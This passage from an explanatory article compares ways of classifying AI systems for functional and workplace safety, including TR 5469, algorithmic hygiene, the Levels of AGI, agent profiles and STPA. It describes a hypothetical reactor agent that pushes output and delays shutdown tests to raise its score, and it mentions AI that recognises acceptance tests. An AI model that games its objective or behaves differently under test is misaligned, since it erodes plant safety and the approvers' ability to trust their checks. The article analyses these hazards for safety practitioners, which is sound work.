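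### A successor still in draft

TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody can certify a product against it. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, an explainer from a testing company, adds that the report doesn't connect AI to safety integrity levels, the reliability grades that functional safety engineers assign to protective systems. An engineer can therefore put the agent at level C without knowing what failure rate to aim for.

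Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be stricter. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three situations, and engineers are supposed to use it with existing functional safety standards. DIN lists Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. According to the proposal published by BSI, the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

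The latest public records suggest that ISO 22440 was still unfinished in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April and lists no later stage. In June, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-related products, still described ISO 22440 as a draft and referred to an appendix on classifying AI tools and qualifying them for use. Engineers in late 2026 were therefore probably still relying on the 2024 report.

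Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, explained in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* why engineers want firmer rules. Today, he wrote, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI for safety, but one day they might ask why he hadn't used it, if it would have prevented an accident. He also found it interesting that engineers are standardising AI safety while people still debate what AI is. The levels of use show how this is possible, since an engineer can work out whether a program affects a shutdown without first settling what counts as intelligence.

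### Algorithmic hygiene and the people on site

Most hazards at work don't involve an automatic shutdown. Industrial hygienists, who protect workers from hazards such as fumes, noise and strain, need a scheme that also covers forklifts and work schedules. Sadowski's *You vs. the Robot Factory* (2025), the source of the imaginary chemical factory run by algorithms, proposes a science of "algorithmic hygiene" that would link the characteristics of AI systems to hazards hygienists already know. The American safety institute NIOSH funded and publicised the work, although the article carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the institute's official position.

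Sadowski separates tangible hazards, which are physical, chemical or biological, from psychosocial ones, which harm people through stress. He argues that software can't create a new tangible hazard because it has no physical substance, but that it can change the risk from existing machinery and chemicals. It can create psychosocial hazards directly. Any of the characteristics in this table could contribute to any type of hazard, and the examples show one link for each.

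| Characteristic of the system | Example | Type of hazard in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and method design | A ventilation system trained in dry California malfunctions in humid Florida | Chemical |
| Trust between workers and the algorithm | Workers override a puzzling setting that was reducing their exposure | Chemical |
| Trust between workers and managers | Workers feel watched, or take the blame for the developer's mistake | Psychosocial |
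| Changes in jobs and skills | Workers have to keep up with the algorithm's pace | Psychosocial |
| Cybersecurity and hardware faults | A dirty sensor fails, or a hacker changes the ventilation | Chemical |

TR 5469 gives a similar example of misplaced distrust. A driver takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too carefully, unaware of black ice on the road. People often propose a human supervisor as the answer to doubts about AI, but both examples show how a supervisor can add a hazard.

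A hygienist using Sadowski's framework at the reactor would ask whether operators understand the agent well enough to know when to overrule it, and who would take the blame after an accident. A review based on "limited memory" or on the shutdown alone could easily miss these questions. The framework also treats removing the AI as a possible safeguard. Sadowski suggests that a door with a switch may be safer than a machine vision system for shutting off machinery when somebody enters a restricted area.

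The framework would probably not reveal the agent's effect on the shutdown, because the characteristics it lists don't include the outcome a system pursues. Sadowski advises practitioners to keep using familiar methods, such as comparing air quality under smart and ordinary ventilation systems. These methods work well for daily exposures but badly for once-in-a-century accidents, because there could be few incident reports or injury claims for decades even if the risk rose tenfold.

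Sadowski and Howard describe another proposal that comes closer to examining a system's goals. Developers and safety practitioners would jointly test the system's "alignment", meaning whether its results match what the developer intended. The reactor's agent might pass this test too, since its designers intended it to raise output. The practitioner would have to question what the designers intended, as well as whether the results match it.

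### Levels for performance, breadth and autonomy

Researchers who study advanced AI have tried to separate the abilities that popular lists combine. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a framework that rates a system's performance on a task against people's, in ascending levels called emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces the framework's definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. A third scale, autonomy, describes how people and the system share the work.

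This corrects one of the main faults of the four types. Deep Blue would rate very high on performance and narrow on generality, instead of ranking at the bottom of a single scale. A safety officer who hears that the reactor's agent is narrow could also learn that it is better than any operator at raising output, so "narrow" would no longer suggest "weak".

But the framework is meant to track progress towards general AI. It has no scale for a system's goals or the equipment it can access. High performance could even be falsely reassuring, because an agent that outperforms 99% of operators on output may be the one that puts the most strain on the shutdown system.

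The ratings also need more work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with making autonomy and generality explicit, but finds that it doesn't fully specify how human percentiles correspond to levels and that there is no fixed procedure for revising them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the framework, finds that existing tests cover too few human abilities and make too limited a comparison with people. It proposes a list of mental abilities for tests to measure. Such tests would describe competence better but would still leave out physical equipment such as valves.

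### A profile for agents

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each agent a profile with four ratings: autonomy (how far it acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised the Google DeepMind framework for treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, and proposed five levels. Their account of agency doesn't require an agent to have mental states like a person's.

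Efficacy is the most useful rating for a safety engineer. It accounts for both how much an agent can change its environment and where it acts.

| How much the agent can change | In a simulation | In the real world, through people | In the physical world, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Almost everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

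For any agent that can act, the score rises by one with each step down the table or to the right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions. By the same reasoning, Evonik's system, which only advises operators, would probably score 2, and the reactor's agent would probably score 3.

The efficacy score also rises when a company gives an existing model new tools, such as control of a depot's valves. A site could repeat its hazard study whenever this happens.

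A one-point gap shouldn't reassure anyone, though. The canteen chatbot also acts through people and can change a little, so it would score 2, the same as a system that advises chemical plant operators. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scores are rough guides and that a real system needs sector-specific analysis. They suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might deserve their own ratings.

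Goal complexity is easier to misread. It runs from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals it can invent for itself, and it measures capability rather than danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard "achieve X without letting Y happen" as more complex than simply achieving X. If the company corrected the agent's target so that it had to raise output without triggering the shutdown more often, its goal complexity would go up and the plant would be safer. An engineer who took the higher rating as a warning would be wrong. The profile records how hard a goal is to pursue, so the engineer still has to ask what the goal is and what it leaves out.

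"Autonomy" means different things in different schemes. In TR 5469, a fully autonomous system can change its own goals or where it operates without outside control. The reactor's agent can do neither, so it is only highly automated. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, it has high autonomy because it works for long periods without direction. A supplier could truthfully describe it either way, so the safety engineer should ask which decisions the agent makes alone.

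Companies may prefer measurements to ratings. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation when it should, and whether people can interrupt it. It argues that these measurements could support a functional safety analysis under TR 5469. They would reveal an agent that ignores its temperature limits. But the reactor's agent never exceeds a limit and can be stopped at any time, so it could score perfectly on all three measures while the accident rate rose.

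### Starting from the accident

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts by treating a plant as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, rather than by classifying the AI. A controller can be a person, a company or a program. The engineer then looks for ways a command could lead to an accident even if no part has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the method and applies it to advanced AI.

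1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths and injuries. It then identifies hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. One is that the reactor overheats while the shutdown is broken. Turning the hazard round gives a safety constraint: the reactor must not overheat while the shutdown is broken.
2. The team draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback they get. The company sets the agent's target and sees its production figures. The agent sets temperatures, receives measurements and tells technicians when to test the shutdown.
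3. The team takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, or to give it too early or too late.
4. The team works out how each unsafe command could come about. These accounts are called loss scenarios.

The third and fourth steps might produce the following entries.

| Unsafe command | When it is dangerous | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| The agent raises the temperature | A small cooling fault would now need the shutdown | Its score rises with output |
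| The agent orders a test too late | A valve may have stuck since the last test | Each test interrupts production |
| The agent doesn't lower the temperature | A test is overdue | Nothing in its data shows that the shutdown may be broken |
| The company doesn't change the agent's target | The shutdown is acting more often | Managers see output but not the number of demands |

The last row shows why the method suits this case. The agent measures temperature correctly and follows its instructions, but the managers don't get the feedback they need to know that those instructions should change. Reviewers who looked only for wrong answers from the AI would have no reason to examine the managers' reports.

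An engineer could also use the drawing to find a problem with functional self-knowledge, which neither the levels of AGI nor the agent profile rates. Acceptance tests give feedback to the people who approve a system, and that feedback is unreliable if the system can recognise a test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the related constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match the real capabilities and autonomy of the AI in use.

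STPA can still miss the hazard if the team forgets to draw the link between the agent and the test dates, because the team then won't examine that command. The car mechanics who overlooked missing branches in a fault tree suggest how easily this could happen. STPA also doesn't calculate how likely an accident is. It could show that late tests and high temperatures are dangerous together, but the company would need the demand rate and the failure probability to decide whether the danger was tolerable.

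### Whether these schemes find more hazards

Good reasons for a scheme don't show that it works when a team uses it in a meeting. A longer form may leave people less time to think, and a team that has rated an agent's autonomy and efficacy may feel that it has finished. Even with eight columns, Chassang and colleagues' matrix had no place for goals.

The evidence for most of these schemes concerns where their ideas came from. The committee drew TR 5469's list of risk factors from a review of the literature. Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with researchers and practitioners, and presented it as a starting point for research. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an AI agent and wrote profiles of four systems: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's driverless cars. These examples show that someone can fill in the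 profile, but not that two engineers would give the same ratings or notice more hazards by using it.

STPA has somewhat more support. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that its steps applied readily to AI in three real cases, and describes PHASE, a version of the method for AI. Students on a graduate course in responsible AI tried PHASE, and their experience helped improve it. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing argument that a particular use of advanced AI would be safe, and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

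That is encouraging, but "may miss" is weaker evidence than a comparison in which other analysts had the same time and did miss the hazards. STPA takes considerable effort, and a team might also find more hazards by spending two extra days talking. The trial proposed for type lists could test STPA too, if every group had the same number of hours and the scorers also counted trivial hazards, because engineers can overlook the three important hazards in a list of 200.

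Until someone runs such a trial, the sensible choice depends on how much time a site has. The levels of use in TR 5469 work as a quick first check, as long as the team doesn't choose level D just because the AI and the shutdown run on separate computers. STPA is probably worth the work for a system that affects, or might affect, a safety function. Sadowski's framework covers the effects on workers that a shutdown analysis leaves out.

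A practitioner who has only an hour with a supplier could start with these questions.

| Question | Source of the idea |
|---|---|
| Can the AI make a safety function act more often, or make it less likely to work? | Bureau of Indian Standards, on levels of use |
| How could the AI raise its score in a way we wouldn't want? | Bureau of Indian Standards, on reward hacking |
| What can it change by itself, what can it change through people, and what couldn't we undo? | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on efficacy |
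| Did it learn in conditions like ours, and will our staff know when to overrule it? | Sadowski, on data design and trust |
| Which of its commands could be dangerous, and when? | *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, on unsafe control actions |
| Who would find out that the risk was rising, and from what information? | *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, on feedback |
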